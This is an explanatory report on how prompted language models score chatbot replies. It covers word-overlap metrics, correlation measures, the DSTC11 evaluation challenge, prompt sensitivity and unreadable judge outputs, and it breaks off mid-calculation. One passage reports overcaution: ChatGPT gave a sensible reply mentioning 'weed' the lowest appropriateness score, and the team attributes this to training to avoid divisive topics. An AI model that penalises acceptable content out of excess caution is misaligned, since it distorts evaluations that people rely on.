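# How reliably prompted language models judge chatbot replies, and how much the prompt matters

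## How does a language model rate a chatbot's reply, and how are its ratings checked?

An LLM judge is a large language model that scores text, often a chatbot's replies. Large language models learn from huge quantities of writing to continue whatever text they receive, so a developer can give one a conversation, a reply and the request "rate this from 1 to 5", and get a rating back. LLM judges are faster and cheaper than human raters. Human rating is so slow and expensive that, as Mehri and Eskenazi observed in *USR* (2020), research teams typically kept it for the finished chatbot and relied on cheap automatic scores until then. But a judge's scores are only useful if they follow the ones people would give. Researchers check this by running the judge on replies that people have already rated and comparing the scores.

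In an invented example, a user tells a chatbot that her sister, who doesn't eat meat, is coming to dinner, and asks what to cook. The chatbot answers, "How about mushroom risotto? You can make it while you chat." Most people would call that a decent reply, but it is difficult to get a program to rate it the same way.

### Why counting shared words fails

Older automatic scores compare the chatbot's reply with a reference, which is a reply that a person wrote at the same point in the conversation. Suppose the reference here is "My lasagne with spinach always goes down well." BLEU, which dialogue researchers borrowed from machine translation, calculates the fraction of a reply's single words, and of its runs of two, three and four words, that also appear in the reference. The score is the geometric mean of these four fractions, with a penalty for replies that are too short. The risotto reply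 shares no words with the reference, so it scores 0.

The reply "My lasagne with beef always goes down well" shares 7 of its 8 words with the reference, 5 of its 7 word pairs, 3 of its 6 three-word sequences and 1 of its 5 four-word sequences. Its BLEU score is the fourth root of the product of those fractions, which is exactly 0.5. This is much higher than the other reply's score, even though this reply serves beef to a vegetarian.

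*How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives a similar pair. One friend suggests seeing a movie. In the reference reply, the other friend declines and suggests something active, while the chatbot agrees and mentions a film about Turing. The chatbot's reply is sensible, but its BLEU score is 0. The wording of a good translation is fairly constrained, whereas an open conversation can continue in many ways. Metrics related to BLEU match less strictly but still have this problem. METEOR also accepts synonyms and shared word stems, and ROUGE-L looks for the longest sequence of words that both replies contain in the same order, but neither would match "risotto" with "lasagne". Collecting several references helps somewhat, though no collection covers every reasonable reply.

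Word counting is also easy to exploit. In *USR*, Mehri and Eskenazi joined the ten most common tokens in one dialogue corpus, mostly punctuation and words like "the" and "of", into a single reply. It beat a trained dialogue model on F-1, another word-overlap score. A judge can work without a reference because it rates the reply against the earlier conversation.

### The parts of a judge prompt

The judge prompt is the full text that the judge receives. In *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, Chiang and Lee (2023) divide it into a task description, a definition of the quality with its rating criteria, the sample to rate, and a closing sentence that asks for the rating. *JudgeMoE* (2026) uses nearly the same parts, plus an optional reference. A simple prompt for rating appropriateness in the dinner conversation might look like this.

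| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Task | Read the conversation and the chatbot's latest reply, then rate the reply. |
| Quality definition | Appropriateness: the reply makes sense as the next thing to say. |
| Scale and rubric | 1 = does not fit the conversation; 3 = fits in part; 5 = fits fully. |
| Few-shot examples (optional) | Two or three other replies, each with the score people gave it. |
| Conversation | The user's message about her sister and dinner. |
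| Reply | "How about mushroom risotto? You can make it while you chat." |
| Answer request | Give one whole number from 1 to 5 and nothing else. |

Many prompts have no rubric (a written description of what each score means) or label only the two ends of the scale. *Three Ways of Using Large Language Models to Evaluate Chat* (Plátek, Hudeček and colleagues, 2023) uses a template for appropriateness whose only explanation of the scores is that a higher one means a more appropriate reply. The judge has to give a "continuous number between 1 and 5", such as 3.7. The template also has a slot for rated examples, and it ends with "Appropriateness Score:", leaving the judge to continue the text with a number.

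### From template to score

A short program copies the conversation and the reply into their slots in the prompt and sends it to the judge, which generates an answer one piece of text at a time. At each step, the judge assigns a probability to every possible next piece. If the program always takes the most likely piece, the same prompt should give the same answer each time. If it picks pieces at random according to their probabilities, the answers vary, and averaging them captures some of that variation. Chiang and Lee draw 20 answers per prompt and use the mean. For the risotto reply, ten 4s and ten 5s would give 4.5, a finer score than a single whole-number answer allows.

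Next, the program has to find the score in the model's answer. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026), which concerns news summaries rather than dialogue, takes the first whole number between 1 and 5. If there is none, it asks the model once more and allows a longer answer. This rule works when the model returns only a digit, but it would record a 1 for "On a scale of 1 to 5, this is a 4". Some answers contain no usable score, so the researcher must decide whether to retry, drop the reply or fill in a number.

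Taking the score from the judge's probabilities avoids having to search its text for one. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effectiveness of Large Language Models*, Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues (2023) asked some of their judges a yes-or-no question, such as whether the reply is relevant to the context. They calculated the score by dividing the probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". For example, if the judge gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" a probability of 0.2, the reply scores 0.75.

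The program repeats this process for every reply in a dataset, and for every quality if each has its own prompt. Generating twenty answers per quality, with four qualities and 360 replies, produces 28,800 ratings.

### What people rated

Raters often score replies on four qualities. Appropriateness is whether the reply suits the conversation so far, relevance is whether it stays on topic, and engagingness is whether it would hold the other person's interest. Overall quality is the rater's general impression. These qualities can overlap. *Designing Precise and Robust Dialogue Response Evaluators* (Zhao, Lala and Kawahara, 2020) collected ratings in which appropriateness and relevance nearly coincide, while grammatical correctness is largely separate, since a grammatical reply can still be inappropriate. The names also vary between papers. The Topical-Chat scores that later work lists under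 "engagingness" were originally answers to the question of whether a reply was dull or interesting.

Most tests of how well language models judge dialogue use a few human-rated datasets. To build each dataset, researchers take conversations from an existing corpus, usually add chatbot replies, and have several people rate the replies.

| Dataset | What people rated | Raters per item |
|---|---|---|
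| Topical-Chat, in *USR* | 360 replies in conversations built around facts, on six qualities including overall quality | 3 |
| Persona-Chat, in *USR* | 300 replies in conversations where each speaker plays a described character, on the same six qualities | 3 |
| DailyDialog, by Zhao and colleagues | 900 replies in everyday conversations, for appropriateness from 1 to 5 | 4 |
| FED | 124 conversations, three replies from each and then the whole conversation, on eighteen qualities plus overall impression | 5 |

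The corpus and the ratings come from different sources, but papers often give both the same name. *DailyDialog* (2017) supplied conversations on ten everyday topics, and the reply ratings came later from other people. *Automatic Evaluation and Moderation of Open-domain Dialogue Systems* (2021) therefore uses the names "DailyDialog-Zhao" and "DailyDialog-Gupta" for two sets of ratings on that corpus. Persona-Chat also has two sets of ratings, because Zhao and colleagues rated 900 replies of their own. For FED, Mehri and Eskenazi hired crowd workers to rate conversations that people had held with two chatbots, Meena and Mitsuku, or with another person (*Unsupervised Evaluation of Interactive Dialog with DialoGPT*, 2020).

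The human scores depend on instructions too. For *USR*, Mehri and Eskenazi gave their raters a deliberately rigid definition of "interesting", because some people find football interesting and others don't. They defined "overall quality" more loosely, so that score depends more on personal taste. The chatbots behind all four datasets date from 2020 or earlier, and may not make the same mistakes as current ones.

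### Comparing the two sets of scores

A correlation coefficient measures how closely the judge's scores move with people's average scores for the same replies. It runs from −1 (exactly opposite) through 0 (no relation) to +1 (exactly together). Here are five invented replies to the dinner question, with rank 1 given to the lowest score.

| Reply | People | Judge | Rank, people | Rank, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
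| My lasagne with beef always goes down well. | 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| I love cooking. | 2 | 4.0 | 2 | 3 |
| Maybe a salad. | 3 | 3.5 | 3 | 2 |
| How about mushroom risotto? You can make it while you chat. | 4 | 4.5 | 4 | 4 |
| Does she eat eggs? An omelette is quick. | 5 | 5.0 | 5 | 5 |

Pearson's correlation measures how well a straight line describes the relation between people's scores and the judge's. People's scores average 3 and the judge's average 3.6. For each reply, the calculation multiplies the human score's difference from 3 by the judge score's difference from 3.6. The five products are 5.2, −0.4, 0, 0.9 and 2.8, which add up to 8.5. The calculation then divides this sum by a measure of the two sets' spread. The squared differences sum to 10 for people and 9.7 for the judge, so the correlation is 8.5 / √(10 × 9.7) = 0.86.

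Spearman's correlation is Pearson's applied to the ranks, so only the order of the replies matters. When there are no ties, it can be calculated from the differences in rank. Here two replies differ by one place each, so the squared differences sum to 2 and the correlation is 1 − (6 × 2) / (5 × 24) = 0.90. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs of replies that both sides order the same way, minus the share they order differently. Five replies make ten pairs, and the judge reverses only one of them by preferring "I love cooking" to the salad, so tau is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.80. *Correlation analysis in clinical and experimental studies* (Miot, 2018) interprets a tau of 0.60 the same way, as 80% of pairs agreeing and 20% disagreeing.

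The same judge on the same replies scores 0.86, 0.90 or 0.80 depending on the formula, so one study's Spearman shouldn't be compared with another's Kendall. Changing the judge's rating of "I love cooking" from 4.0 to 3.6 would raise Pearson to 0.91 but leave the other two unchanged, because they depend only on rank order. Rank measures are arguably safer for 1-to-5 ratings, since the step from 1 to 2 may not be as large as the step from 4 to 5. Verbal labels don't help compare studies, because researchers use them differently. Miot calls anything from 0.31 to 0.5 weak, whereas in *USR* Mehri and Eskenazi describe correlations above 0.4 as moderate to strong.

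None of the three coefficients measures whether the judge's scores equal people's scores. If every judge score in the table were halved, all three would stay the same. In papers on judges, "agreement with people" nearly always means correlation in this sense, so a judge can agree closely with people and still score replies far too high. If a judge gives every reply a 4, its correlation with people is undefined, because its scores don't vary and the formula divides by zero.

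Cohen's kappa compares two raters' verdicts directly. It takes the share of cases on which they agree, subtracts the share expected by chance, and divides by the largest value that difference could have. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) gives the example of two obstetricians who sort 20 fetal heart traces into normal and abnormal. They agree on 17 of the 20, a share of 0.85. One calls 30% abnormal and the other 45%, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.30 × 0.45 + 0.70 × 0.55 = 0.52, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.69. Kappa suits yes-or-no verdicts, but on a five-point scale its plain form treats ratings of 4 and 5 as disagreeing just as much as ratings of 1 and 5, which is why Mehri and Eskenazi chose correlation for the *USR* ratings.

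Researchers can also measure repeat agreement, which is how often a judge gives the same verdict when the identical prompt is run again. This does not measure accuracy, since a judge can make the same mistake every time.

### What changes when the prompt changes

Two judge prompts can differ only in wording. "Rate how appropriate the reply is" and "Score the appropriateness of the reply" mean the same thing, so a perfect judge would give the same scores with either. Other edits change the question, by redefining appropriateness, adding a rubric or a few rated examples, or replacing appropriateness with relevance. These edits should change the scores, ideally bringing them closer to human ratings. An edit can also change only the form of the answer, by requiring a bare number, a yes or no, or an explanation before the score.

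Rephrasing a prompt can also change what it asks. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of rephrased prompts, includes one version that casts the model as an expert judge and asks whether a reply is "interesting and compelling". Another casts it as a binary classifier and asks only whether the reply is interesting. Both call for a yes or no answer, but a reply can be mildly interesting without being compelling, so comparing the two versions tests slightly more than the effect of wording.

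The available answer forms depend on whether the model is closed or open-weight. A closed model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, runs only on its owner's service, and the owner decides what users can see and when to withdraw a version. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 2, and run that version for as long as they like. When Zhang and colleagues ran their comparison, they could not get output probabilities from the closed models, so they extracted written scores from those and used the probability of "Yes" for the open-weight ones. A gap between the two groups in such a comparison reflects the scoring method as well as the models.

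### Replies, conversations and chatbots

Each correlation is also computed at one of three levels. At reply level, the judge scores one reply given the conversation before it, as in the dinner example. *Simple LLM Prompting is State-of-the-Art for Robust and Multilingual Dialogue Evaluation* (2023) defines this as a function that takes a context and a response and returns a score. At dialogue level, the judge scores the whole conversation, including qualities that a single reply cannot show, such as whether the chatbot contradicts itself or recovers from a mistake. At system level, the correlation is between each chatbot's average score from the judge and its average score from people.

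The system-level correlation is often the highest of the three, because averaging partly cancels both the judge's errors on single replies and the noise in people's ratings. But it is calculated from far fewer points, one per chatbot. A dataset may hold hundreds of replies from only a few chatbots, and *A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics* (2021) warns that two of the datasets it covers contain just two systems each. Two points always lie on a straight line, so the correlation for those datasets can only be +1 or −1 unless the averages tie, and a judge that guessed at random would score +1 half the time.

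## What did the 2023 DSTC11 challenge show about fragile judge prompts?

The Dialog System Technology Challenge (DSTC) is a series of competitions in which research teams build programs for the same task and the organisers score them on hidden data. The eleventh, DSTC11, held in 2023, had a track for programs that rate chatbot replies. Several teams entered prompted language models, only months after ChatGPT came out. Newer models have long superseded all of them, so their scores are no guide to current judges. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for the last GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model family the teams used under the name ChatGPT, so nobody can run those judges again. The case is still useful because one team, from Charles University in Prague, described in detail how its prompts failed.

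### The task and its data

The Charles team entered the track's English-only "robust" task, which tested whether a scoring program did as well on reworded text as on the original. Rodríguez-Cantelar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Overview of Robust and Multilingual Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* that the organisers reworded the text to be rated, either with a paraphrasing program or by translating it into another language and back. The organisers did not reword any judge prompts, so the evidence about prompts comes from the teams' own experiments.

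Each entry had to score every turn (one speaker's contribution) for appropriateness, relevance, content richness and grammatical correctness. A content-rich turn is informative, with long sentences that mention several things. In one conversation that the Charles team rated for practice, a speaker says that pets would get in the way of travelling, but later claims to take dogs and cats on trips. The team gave that last turn a 4 for content richness and a 2 for each of the other qualities. For each quality, the organisers calculated Spearman's correlation between an entry's scores and the human ratings, and they ranked the entries by the mean of the four correlations.

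The test set had 2,105 turns. Of these, 1,701 came from conversations that students held with ChatGPT, GPT-3.5 and Meta's BlenderBot 3 between November 2022 and March 2023, and 404 came from the previous challenge. Plátek and colleagues, the Charles team, report a test set of 130,000 turns, but the organisers give that figure for a collection of Chinese development data. The organisers hired crowd workers to rate the new conversations, and found that agreement between raters was close to random unless they used a pool of workers already known from similar jobs.

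The organisers also supplied a baseline, Deep AM-FM, that doesn't use a prompt. It turns the reply and the sentence before it into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and measures how similar they are. A second model calculates how probable the reply is in that context. The baseline's score is the average of the similarity and the probability.

### Three systems from Charles University

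The team built its three systems in two weeks. None of the available data had ratings for exactly these four qualities, so the team converted the ratings in older datasets using its own formulas. It also rated 156 practice turns by hand and used them to choose between prompts, wrongly assuming that these turns resembled the test set.

The first system used fixed prompts with three open-weight models: GPT-NeoX-20B, OPT-30B and Tk-Instruct-11B. Each prompt covered one quality and included the same two rated examples from DailyDialog. The team submitted OPT-30B's scores for appropriateness and relevance, and Tk-Instruct's for content richness, because those combinations had done best.

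For the second system, the team still prompted the open models but ignored their text output. Instead, it trained a regressor, a small neural network that predicts numbers, to turn the models' internal representations of the answer into four scores. Every turn therefore gets a score, even if the model's answer is nonsense.

The third system chose the examples in ChatGPT's prompt separately for each turn. It stored the rated conversations as embeddings, then found the conversations most similar to the new turn and copied them into the prompt with their scores.

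| System | Mean Spearman over four qualities |
|---|---|
| Charles: fixed prompts, open-weight models | 0.081 |
| Charles: regressor on model embeddings | 0.174 |
| Organisers' baseline, no prompt | 0.339 |
| Charles: ChatGPT with retrieved examples | 0.419 |
| Winning entry | 0.489 |

ChatGPT put the team in second place. The other two systems did much worse than a baseline that only measures similarity and probability.

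The regressor's low score probably reflects a data mistake more than a weakness in the method. Human scores in the FED data run from 0 to 2.2, but the team trained on them as if they ran from 1 to 5, so the regressor learned to give a very good FED reply about a 2. The retrieved examples shown to ChatGPT came from the same datasets and used the same converted scores, so some of them may have been wrongly scaled too.

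### How the fixed prompts failed

The open-weight models often treated part of the conversation as an instruction and wrote the next line of the chat instead of rating the turn. Given the dinner conversation, such a model might output "Great, she loves mushrooms!" when the program needs a score such as 4. This isn't very surprising for OPT-30B, because Meta trained it only to continue text, and the most likely continuation of a long conversation is often more conversation.

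When the program could not find a score in the model's answer, it recorded a 3, the middle of the scale. Good and bad turns alike received this default, which weakens any correlation. Plátek and colleagues consider the number of usable answers the largest factor in the system's low score. But they don't give a failure rate for the submission, so it is hard to tell how much of the low score came from unreadable answers and how much from bad ratings.

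The team replaced the scores for grammatical correctness with random numbers because most of the answers were malformed. Rodríguez-Cantelar and colleagues give a slightly different reason, that the model's grammar scores were constant and therefore uninformative. Both accounts could be true, because a column filled mostly with 3s is nearly constant. The random scores lowered the mean, since their correlation with anything should be about zero. But they can't explain the result on their own, because the other three qualities averaged only about 0.11 if grammar contributed exactly zero.

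The prompts were also fragile during development. The team repeatedly found a prompt that looked promising, then ran it on conversations with a different chatbot and got malformed answers. It tested each rephrased prompt on DailyDialog, whose conversations are short and tidy, while most of the test turns came from long chats with newer chatbots. Using models trained to follow instructions, asking about one quality at a time, and including rated examples each seemed to make answers more readable. The team calls these experiments informal and gives no numbers for them, so the results are better treated as practical tips than as findings.

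### How the winning team combined prompting with trained metrics

The winning entry, DialEvalML, came from John Mendonça and colleagues, who describe it in *Simple LLM Prompting is State-of-the-Art for Robust and Multilingual Dialogue Evaluation*. It combines ChatGPT's ratings with four scores from smaller models:

- Valid sentence prediction comes from a model that learned to recognise sentences with shuffled, missing or repeated words.
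- Next sentence prediction comes from a model that learned to tell the real next reply from a random one.
- Masked language modelling measures how hard the words of the reply are to predict.
- Engagement comes from a model trained on Reddit posts and the reactions they received.

The ChatGPT prompt is very short, with no rubric or examples. It requests a rating of the response from 1 to 5 on a named quality, given the context, and ends with "Provide a single score and nothing else." ChatGPT sometimes continued the conversation here too, but the winning team's program repeated the request until it got a score. The team set the temperature to 0, which makes the model output its most likely answer, but the scores still varied a little between three identical runs.

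The team then calculated a weighted sum for each quality, with weights based on how well each score had correlated with human ratings in the development data. ChatGPT's ratings received most of the weight for appropriateness, relevance and grammar, but the trained models received about two-thirds of it for content richness. Each sum included ChatGPT's ratings for all four qualities. For appropriateness, its relevance and grammar ratings each counted slightly more than its appropriateness rating, which suggests that ChatGPT did not distinguish sharply between the four qualities.

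Because the team submitted four versions, it is possible to see what each part added.

| Version of the winning system | Mean Spearman |
|---|---|
| Trained models only | 0.332 |
| ChatGPT's rating for each quality, used directly | 0.443 |
| Weighted sum of ChatGPT's four ratings | 0.476 |
| Weighted sum of ChatGPT and the trained models | 0.489 |

Nearly all of the success came from ChatGPT. The trained models took months of work, compared with about a day for the prompt, but on their own they scored slightly below the baseline. Adding them to ChatGPT's weighted ratings raised the score by only 0.013.

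The plain ChatGPT prompt, at 0.443, also did better than the Charles team's ChatGPT prompt with retrieved examples, at 0.419. The examples may not explain the gap, because the prompts also differed in wording and score format (a single score versus a decimal number), and the teams handled unreadable answers differently.

In the turns the winning team examined where ChatGPT's rating differed from the human one by more than 3 points, ChatGPT's was always lower. In one case, a chatbot said that a 1975 tennis racket "was manufactured by weed". People rated the reply 4.7 for appropriateness, while ChatGPT rated it 1, with the explanation that the mention of weed might seem confusing or inappropriate. The team suspects that ChatGPT's training to avoid divisive topics was responsible.

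The advantage of prompting did not extend to judging whole conversations. In that part of the robust task, the baseline came first with 0.480, and the winning team's combined system reached 0.303. Both scores are quite uncertain because there were only 59 conversations.

### Testing the examples separately

After the challenge, Plátek and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that adds or removes parts of a system to see what each one does. They looked only at appropriateness, and compared a newer, June 2023 version of ChatGPT with the small, newly released Llama 2 7B Chat. They used two prompts, called "tidied" and "refined" here. The tidied prompt is close to the original, but has consistent line breaks and works with or without examples. The refined prompt has further changes that the team developed by trial and error on DailyDialog.

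| Prompt | Rated examples | ChatGPT, June version | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refined | None | 0.454 | 0.331 |
| Refined | Two fixed | 0.614 | 0.376 |
| Refined | Two retrieved | 0.596 | 0.368 |
| Tidied | None | – | 0.391 |
| Tidied | Two fixed | – | 0.355 |
| Tidied | Two retrieved | 0.546 | 0.376 |

The first two rows give the cleanest result because only the examples change. Two fixed examples raised ChatGPT's correlation by 0.160 and Llama 2's by 0.045. Looking up similar examples for each turn did no better than using the same two. With about 2,100 turns, chance can shift a correlation by roughly 0.02, so the small differences between fixed and retrieved examples may be due to chance. The experiment also doesn't show whether a different fixed pair would have worked as well.

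Llama 2 scored highest, at 0.391, with the tidied prompt and no examples, and adding examples to that prompt lowered its score slightly. Refining the prompt further raised ChatGPT's score from 0.546 to 0.596 with retrieved examples, but lowered Llama 2's from 0.391 to 0.331 without examples. A developer who tuned the prompt on ChatGPT and then switched to Llama 2 to save money could therefore end up with a worse judge than if they had kept the earlier prompt.

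Unreadable answers can't explain the gap between the two models this time, because they made up less than 1% of the answers in every test. Llama 2's highest rate of unreadable answers, 0.98%, occurred with its best-scoring prompt. Adding examples reduced its unreadable answers with the tidied prompt but increased them with the refined one. The gap therefore reflects how well the models rated the turns, but comparing one small open-weight model with one closed model can't show whether openness played a part.

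The rise in ChatGPT's appropriateness score from 0.488 in the challenge to 0.614 in the ablation can't be credited to the prompt alone, because the model version and the examples also changed. The challenge entry used the March 2023 version of ChatGPT with the original prompt and retrieved examples, while the 0.614 came from the June version with the refined prompt and fixed examples. The smaller rise from 0.488 to 0.546, where both prompts use retrieved examples, still combines a new model version with a tidier prompt. Running the old prompt on the June version would have separated the effect of the model from that of the prompt.

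The same problem affects the test of whether to ask about one quality per call or all four at once, because the single-quality prompt had retrieved examples and the combined prompt had fixed ones. With the March version, appropriateness scored 0.488 when rated alone and 0.362 when the prompt asked for all four ratings. With the June version, the scores were 0.546 and 0.533. If the examples made little difference, combining the ratings lowered the score considerably with the older version but only slightly with the newer one. A combined prompt needs a quarter as many calls, so a loss of 0.013 could be acceptable.

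### How the judge did on each chatbot's replies

Plátek and colleagues also split their challenge results by the source of the turns. The judge scored 0.488 for appropriateness on the whole test set, but did worse on the turns from each of the three chatbots that supplied most of the data.

| Source of the turns | Appropriateness | Relevance | Content richness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole test set | 0.488 | 0.361 | 0.452 |
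| BlenderBot 3 | 0.383 | 0.287 | 0.303 |
| ChatGPT | 0.122 | 0.060 | 0.181 |
| GPT-3 | 0.091 | 0.007 | 0.242 |

The judge correctly gave ChatGPT's replies high scores, but could barely tell the better ones from the worse. Much of the overall correlation came from telling the sources apart, which is easier than ranking replies from a single chatbot. Plátek and colleagues concluded that such judges were usable for comparing chatbots but not for rating individual turns.

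Part of the 0.488 may also come from mismatched rating scales. In two of the older subsets, people scored replies from 0 to 1 instead of 1 to 5, and the organisers pooled the scores without converting them. Almost every turn in those subsets therefore ranks below the rest of the test set, however good it is. A judge could have improved its result just by giving the older chatbots' replies low scores.

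### What happened in the next challenge

Some researchers took the difficulty with newer chatbots as a sign that the tests were out of date. *On the Benchmarking of LLMs for Open-Domain Dialogue Evaluation* (2024) argues that rating fluency and relevance is no longer useful, because modern chatbots rarely fail at either, and that evaluations should prioritize coherence and common sense.

In 2025, DSTC12 moved to rating whole conversations on ten qualities, including empathy, trust and curiosity. *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that entrants could use only open models with fewer than 13 billion parameters. The organisers' baseline, a single prompt asking Llama 3 8B for all ten ratings at once, came first with a mean correlation with human ratings of 0.168. That average ignores minus signs, so even qualities on which the judge tended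 to disagree with people raised it. With the signs included, the mean falls to about 0.12. These scores aren't comparable with those from 2023, since the qualities, the chatbots and the level of rating all changed. The test conversations came from six newer chatbots, and all the automatic judges favoured Mistral's, which people had ranked significantly lower.

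## What happens when the judge's answer cannot be read as a score?

An answer is unreadable if the scoring program cannot extract a valid score from it. Unreadable answers worsened the results of the open-weight judges that Plátek and colleagues entered in DSTC11. They are much rarer now, but some judges still produce them at least a fifth of the time. The program can also extract a wrong number from an answer without detecting the error.

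### What a simple extraction rule does with bad answers

In this invented example, the judge prompt asks for a whole number from 1 to 5 for the mushroom risotto reply, and a properly formatted answer would have been 4. The program takes the first whole number from 1 to 5 that it finds in the judge's answer.

| Problem | Judge's answer | Extracted score |
|---|---|---|
| Continues the conversation | "Lovely idea! Will 1 bag of rice be enough?" | 1 |
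| Extra prose | "It suits a vegetarian guest, so I'd give it a 4." | 4 |
| Grade in words | "Highly appropriate." | None |
| Several numbers | "Relevance 5, tone 3, so 4 overall." | 5 |
| A range | "3–4" | 3 |
| Off the scale | "8/10" | None |
| Refusal | "I can't assess dietary advice." | None |
| Cut off by a token limit | "The user has 1 guest who doesn't eat meat, and the chatbot suggests" | 1 |

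Only the answer with extra prose gives the right score. Three answers give no score, and the program records them as failures. The other four give a wrong number without an error, so they are not counted as failures.

Taking the last number instead of the first would fix "Relevance 5, tone 3, so 4 overall", but it would turn "4 out of 5" into a 5. It is safer to have the judge mark its score and to search only for the mark. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), a study of a judge that compares two answers, looks for a verdict in double brackets, then in single brackets. It uses the judge's final statement, so verdicts discussed along the way don't count. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) accepts a whole number only at the start of the answer or right after "Score:". An answer with several numbers and no clear marker counts as a failure. Strict rules like this produce more failures, but failures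 are easier to deal with than wrong scores because they are visible.

A program that reads the score from the judge's probabilities can also fail without an error message. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a judge, Qwen2.5-72B, that rates text from 0 to 100. One way to get its score is to average the possible numbers, weighting each by its probability of being the next token (tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). This only works if every number is a single token. Qwen writes numbers one digit at a time, so the program would have read an 85 as an 8. Every coherence score would have fallen below the study's minimum, and the program would have rejected every response. The researchers found the problem because they tested the judge before scoring anything. Comparing a few dozen extracted scores with the raw answers, including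 scores that look valid, would catch most mistakes of this kind.

### Refusals and cut-off answers

When a judge refuses to answer, there is no score to extract, so refusals need a separate count. In *JudgeSense* (2026), Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang test whether judges give the same verdict when the instruction is reworded. They count an answer as a refusal only if the model's provider flags it as one, and providers use different flags. Anthropic uses "refusal", OpenAI-compatible services use "content_filter", and Google uses "SAFETY" or "RECITATION". A program that recognised only one provider's flags would count no refusals for the others.

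Unreadable answers and refusals affect the results differently. When a judge answers one wording properly and the other with unreadable text, Bellibatlu and colleagues count the pair as a disagreement. When the judge refuses one of them, they remove the pair, because there is no second judgement to compare. If refusals counted as verdicts, a judge that refused everything would look perfectly consistent. They still count how many pairs have exactly one refusal, because in those pairs the rewording changed whether the judge answered.

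A judge's answer is most likely to be cut off before the verdict when the judge explains itself first. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) gives the clearest case, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro compared pairs of chatbot answers to 80 prompts. About 24% of its verdicts were unreadable because the output reached the 4,096-token limit before the verdict appeared. Explanations for this judging prompt normally take a few hundred tokens, so Ayyagari concludes that the judge had got stuck repeating itself. The probable trigger was an unusually low limit that the experiment deliberately set on the model's internal reasoning. A higher output limit would probably only have allowed more repetition.

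Other judges reach the token limit before they give a score. A limit of five or ten tokens is enough for "4" but not for "Here is my assessment of the reply: 4". Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore allow every judge 1,024 tokens, which adds no cost when a judge answers with one word.

### How often current judges fail

*Inside the Unfair Judge* gives the most detailed breakdown of unreadable outputs. Seven judges were told to rate answers from 1 to 10 and output only one whole number. The share of unreadable outputs ranged from 0.9% for GPT-4.1 to 2.6% for Llama 3.1 8B. Depending on the judge, 22% to 42% of these failures were grades in words, such as "Score: high", and 11% to 47% were cut-off outputs. The rest were numbers off the scale and ranges like "7–8".

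Judges that answer in JSON, a standard notation for labelled data such as {"score": 4}, can give even fewer unreadable answers. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) checked 486,620 answers from a judge that graded responses to cybersecurity questions, and found valid JSON in at least 99.99% of them. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference* (2026) found no unreadable answers among 72,620, although nothing forced the judge to keep to the format.

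In some tests, though, a judge often gave answers that could not be read as a score. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tests whether safety judges change their verdicts when their prompts are rewritten. Gemini Flash returned malformed JSON for 153 of the 735 rewritten cases, or 21%, while the three other judges had no such failures. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) had judges assess code comments in several languages. One large Qwen3 model gave answers that were almost always readable in most settings, but often unreadable when it had to reason step by step about Greek comments. Some judges also returned valid but empty JSON, which is missed when only parsing errors are counted.

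These studies graded test answers, safety responses and code comments, so failure rates may differ for ordinary conversation. They show that a low failure rate with one judge, language and prompt does not guarantee a low rate with a different combination.

### Dropping, retrying and repairing

The simplest remedy is to drop the replies that have no score. If failures are random, the expected correlation stays the same, but losing 30% of the replies widens its margin of error by about 20%. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026), a study of simulated legal conversations, takes roughly this approach. Its program logs the error and continues without retrying or filling in a score.

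Retrying keeps more of the data and works well when failures are occasional. It works less well when the program always takes the model's most likely output, because the same prompt then tends to give the same bad answer. One of Ayyagari's comparisons failed in all ten runs. Adding randomness or a reminder about the format may produce a usable answer, but the difficult replies are then judged slightly differently from the rest.

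Repair means working out which score the judge's answer contains. Researchers can do this by hand, as Zhang and colleagues did for some answers in their 2023 comparison. This is uncontroversial for "I'd give it a 4", but someone who converts "Highly appropriate" or "3–4" into a number is partly choosing the score themselves. Whoever repairs the answers shouldn't see the human ratings, because those ratings could influence the choice.

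A program can fix routine formatting problems in the judge's answer. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026), models with at least 1.5 billion parameters reliably included the requested JSON somewhere in their output, but only a few consistently returned only the JSON. To remove extra text, *Reading Between The Lines* keeps only what lies between the first opening brace and the last closing one, including the braces. That fails if the judge leaves out the closing brace, which Gemini 1.5 Pro sometimes did. The program in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference* also removes formatting marks around the JSON. If it still can't parse the answer, it searches for one of the permitted labels, though it never needed to do so.

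### What substituted scores do to the correlation

Some researchers fill in the missing scores so that every judge has one for every reply. The substitute can be a constant, like the 3s in the DSTC11 entry, or a random score, as in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024), by Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues. Both weaken the correlation with human scores. The calculation below, which shows by how much, was done for this report and is not a published result.

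Suppose a share p of the judge's answers cannot be read as a score, and that these failures are unrelated to the quality of the reply or the score it would have received. Without failures, the Pearson correlation would be r, which is the covariance (the average product of differences from the means) divided by the product of the two standard deviations.

A constant doesn't rise or fall with people's scores, so the failed replies add nothing to the covariance, which shrinks to (1 − p) times its original value. The variance of the judge's scores changes from s² to (1 − p)(1 + p·d²)s², where d is the distance between the constant and the judge's original mean score, measured in standard deviations. The remaining scores contribute (1 − p)s² to the new variance, and the gap between them and the constant contributes p(1 − p)d²s².

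The human scores haven't changed, so the new correlation is

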